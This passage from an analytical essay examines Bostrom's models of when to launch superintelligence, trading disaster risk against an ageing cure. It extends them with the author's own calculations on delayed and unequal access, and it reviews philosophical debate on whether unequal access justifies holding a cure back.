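This holds for any $x$ below about 97 per cent, because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, so a one-in-35 chance of success breaks even. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit on $x$ would be 98.6 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

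### Adding a delay

In this test everyone gets the treatment on the day of the launch. It is easy to add a wait, although Bostrom does not do so. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant yearly risk of death of 1 in 40. With that risk, the chance of surviving a wait of $T$ years is $e^{-T/40}$, and life expectancy after a successful launch becomes:

$$L(T) = 40\,(1 - e^{-T/40}) + 1400\,e^{-T/40}$$

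Life expectancy with a wait of $T$ years, $L(T)$, is the sum of two parts. The first is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The second is the 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living long enough to get them. For a ten-year wait, that chance is 78 per cent and life expectancy is about 1,100 years. Launching then breaks even at a risk of $1 - 40/L(T)$.

The table gives this break-even risk for several kinds of access. The last two columns use assumptions from Bostrom's later models. With a 3 per cent discount rate, each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the year before it. "Diminishing value" means that an extra year is worth less to someone who already expects a long life. In Bostrom's main version, doubling a person's discounted years multiplies their total value by only about 1.67.

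| When people get the treatment | Life expectancy after a successful launch (years) | Break-even risk | With 3% discounting | With discounting and diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 35% |
| After 10 years | 1,099 | 96% | 31% | 24% |
| After 40 years | 540 | 93% | 8% | 6% |
| One person in ten at launch, the rest never | 176 | 77% | 7% | 5% |
| Never | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

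Without discounting, a 40-year wait lowers the limit by only about four points, even though more than six in ten people would die before the treatment reached them. The survivors would gain so many years that the average stays far above 40.

Delay matters much more if future years are discounted. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the treatment less than doubles the value of a life. If it arrives 40 years late, little of that gain is left. Delay also matters more if the treatment is modest. For a treatment that raised life expectancy only to 60, a ten-year wait would lower the undiscounted limit from 33 to 28 per cent, and a 40-year wait to about 16 per cent.

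### What the averages hide

The 77 per cent in the fourth row comes from averaging life expectancy over two groups with opposite interests. The one person in ten who gets the treatment gains from launching at any risk of disaster below 97 per cent. The other nine gain nothing from the treatment, so any risk makes them worse off. At a 50 per cent risk, launching would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 88, but lower it from 40 to 20 for nine people in ten.

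If nobody knew which group they would be in, 77 per cent would be a reasonable limit for each person. But people know something about their chances. A surgeon in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi can both guess that the surgeon would be treated first.

The zero in the last row assumes that superintelligence brings no other benefit to people who don't get the cure. If it made their lives twice as good without making them longer, they would break even at a risk of 50 per cent. Even with a slow spread of the cure, then, poor people could still gain from a launch if income, food and other medicine reached them sooner.

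The constant risk of 1 in 40 also leaves out differences between ages. In rich countries, roughly half of today's 80-year-olds would die during a ten-year wait, but only about one in a hundred 20-year-olds would.

### When to launch

Bostrom's later models ask when to launch, on the assumption that safety research makes a disaster less likely each year. In the simplest of them, the chance of disaster starts at $p_0$ and falls at a steady rate $r$. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much in ordinary deaths as it would gain in safety:

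$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death now, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ is the risk after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the chance of disaster starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the chance is about 19 per cent. With 3 per cent discounting, the best wait is 11.3 years.

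A lag between launch and treatment lengthens the best wait much more with discounting than without it. Without discounting, a 40-year lag lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.8. With discounting, a ten-year lag lengthens it from 11.3 years to 14.6, and a 40-year lag to 27.5, because someone who cares less about the distant future has little reason to hurry towards a treatment that would arrive 40 years after the launch. These figures are not Bostrom's. They assume that the lag would be the same whenever the launch happened, and they leave out every benefit except longer life.

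Bostrom's more detailed models divide the time before deployment into phases. He expects safety research to speed up sharply for a while once researchers have a system they can study directly. The best course in many of his scenarios is to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deployment.

If a cure for ageing arrived before superintelligence, the case for delaying superintelligence would be stronger, because fewer people would die during the delay. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. The world could then spend 50 years on safety research at the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years today. But this holds only for people who have the treatment. If it reached one person in ten, the rest would still die at today's rate. Critics online noted that Bostrom never estimates how likely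 such an early cure is, although it could greatly change his conclusions. He does say that an early cure is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

### What Bostrom says about access

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general ability would quickly cut death rates, because many new treatments must go through long trials and then need "further time to achieve globally significant scale". But his models assume that everyone's risk of death falls on the day superintelligence arrives. Although a superintelligence might shorten trials and speed up delivery, even a one-year wait would lead to about 41 million more deaths.

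In the paper's section on distribution, Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. Old and sick people cannot wait long, and poor people have less to lose because their lives are harder now. Giving extra weight to the worst-off, which philosophers call prioritarianism, also makes the best date for everyone earlier. The younger populations of poor countries might weaken this argument, but Bostrom answers that people there still have fewer years left on average because their life expectancy is so much lower. He also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about 70, an idea that would favour a later launch.

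He notes that citizens of the country leading AI development might gain more than others, but treats the question of who would benefit as outside the paper's scope.

This gap weakens Bostrom's conclusion about the poor, which assumes that they would get the treatment about as soon as everyone else. Past medicines suggest that they would get it last. With 3 per cent discounting, someone treated at launch breaks even at a risk of 44 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for someone who has to wait 40 years. If longer life were the only benefit, poor people could have good reason to want a later launch than rich people do, the opposite of what Bostrom concludes. Large early gains in poor people's incomes could restore his conclusion.

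### Criticism of the argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and only their well-being, when many people also care about what happens after their death. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because old people who would delay a launch for their grandchildren's sake are balanced by young people who would hurry it for their grandparents' sake. Haggstrom replies that this still ignores concern for people not yet born. He also expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000.

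His other main objection is that the paper does not address consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. Unequal access makes this objection stronger. A failed launch would kill everyone, but for decades a successful one might extend only some people's lives, so those who got access last would be taking the same risk for a smaller reward.

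Other critics pointed to a footnote where Bostrom allows that $x$ could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch also passes the simple test if it is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that the test shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Anyone who accepts that reply should also be wary of using average life expectancy as a guide when a cure would reach only some people.

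Bostrom defended the narrow focus on people now alive as one part of a more complicated moral view, a part he thought worth working out separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Haggstrom sees a risk that policymakers will read the result as advice.

### Whether unequal access is a reason to hold a cure back

Most philosophers who have written about unequal access to a cure for ageing don't think it would be better not to develop one, or to keep it off the market until everyone could have it, even if it would reach the rich decades before the poor.

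Harris, who gave the example of the twins with cancer, thinks justice is the main ethical problem with extending life, but he doesn't think it justifies a ban. European surgeons perform many organ transplants while surgeons in poor countries perform few or none. He suggests that perhaps Europeans should feel wicked about this, but not that they should stop operating. He argues that justice requires a serious and realistic effort to share the treatment. He also says a ban would be hard to confine to life extension. If the only cure for a 40-year-old's heart disease would also let her live to 300, a ban would mean telling her that she had to die. Harris told Live Science that short-term injustice may be justified when it is the only way to reach a fairer position later.

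In *Collective suttee* (2004), John K. Davis, the philosopher who used television as an example in the World Economic Forum article, compares a ban on life extension to suttee, the custom of burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres. Under a ban, people who could have lived longer would not be allowed to outlive the rest. Davis argues that taking something from those who have it is unjustified when those without it gain little or nothing, and that the burden on people left out is probably too small to justify a ban.

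Davis accepts that unequal access can be a burden. If your neighbours can live to 190 and you die at 80, your death may be worse than it would have been in a world where everyone died at about 90. He suggests measuring the difference by multiplying the extra years a treatment would bring by your chance of getting it. By this measure, a 20 per cent chance of 100 extra years makes death worse by 20 years, and a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 extra years from a full cure makes it worse by about 140. But a ban would remove this burden only by taking away the chance of treatment, which would leave the person no better off.

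Davis's 2018 book *New Methuselahs* proposes policies to speed up life extension. In a review of the book, the philosopher Nicholas Agar finds Davis too optimistic about the effects of life extension on society and urges caution.

The argument against a ban is a case of the levelling-down objection. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) presents this as a problem for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. If it is, then blinding everyone who can see would make the world better in one way, because it would remove the inequality between the sighted and the blind. Many people find this absurd. On the same view, a ban that left everyone to die at 80 would be an improvement in one way, though it helped nobody.

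Most egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can reply that a ban would be worse overall. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that levelling down is better in one respect, but argues that the objection rests on the false principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any way unless it is worse for somebody. Parfit himself had found cases that cast doubt on this principle. Suppose a policy changes which children are born, and those who are born have poorer lives than the others would have had. The outcome seems worse, yet nobody is worse off, because these children would not otherwise have existed.

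Another reply is that inequality is unjust when someone is responsible for it, but not bad in itself. People who hold this view can condemn a company that charges more than poor countries can afford for a tablet that is cheap to make, without having to welcome a disaster that makes everyone equally badly off. But on some versions, justice applies only within a community, so rich countries would owe nothing to foreigners who were still waiting. Parfit notes that this restriction matters a great deal, because the greatest inequalities are between countries.

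Prioritarians care about how badly off people are, not about the gap between them and others. They would count an early cure for the rich as an improvement, provided it left the poor no worse off. According to a survey of the debate, *Prioritarianism* (2014), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Campbell Brown argue that prioritarianism also faces the levelling-down objection.

The objection has force only if the people left out lose nothing when others live longer. In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (2025), Michael Blake argues that they would lose something. Democracy depends on citizens taking one another's interests seriously, and he thinks this is easier when rich and poor live through the same stages at about the same ages. If the rich expected to live to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean different things to them, and the rich might come to see the poor as a different kind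 of creature. He offers no direct evidence for this effect, though he cites research suggesting that wealthy people already tend to explain poverty by supposed defects in the poor. But Blake does not think this possible harm is a decisive reason to condemn life extension.

In *The ethics case for longevity science*, Han and de Magalhães (2026) argue that governments should deal with unequal access through subsidies, regulation and public investment, not by stopping research. They also expect prices to fall, though a low price alone has not ensured access to earlier medicines. De Magalhães is chief scientific officer of a company developing rejuvenation treatments.

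The model of deaths while waiting also gives a reason not to hold a cure back until everyone could have it on the same day. If preparations took 20 years, 827 million people would die of ageing in the meantime, as many as if the cure had gone on sale immediately and taken 40 years to reach everyone. Preparations would probably also take longer without early buyers to pay for factories.

None of this settles whether to speed up AI for the sake of a cure. The levelling-down objection to banning a tablet is that a ban would take it from some people without helping the rest. Slowing a dangerous technology would help the people who would wait decades for the cure, or never get it, by sparing them a risk they share with everyone else, so the objection doesn't apply to them. But some people whom an early cure would have saved would die, so the size of the risk and the number of people the cure would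 reach both matter.
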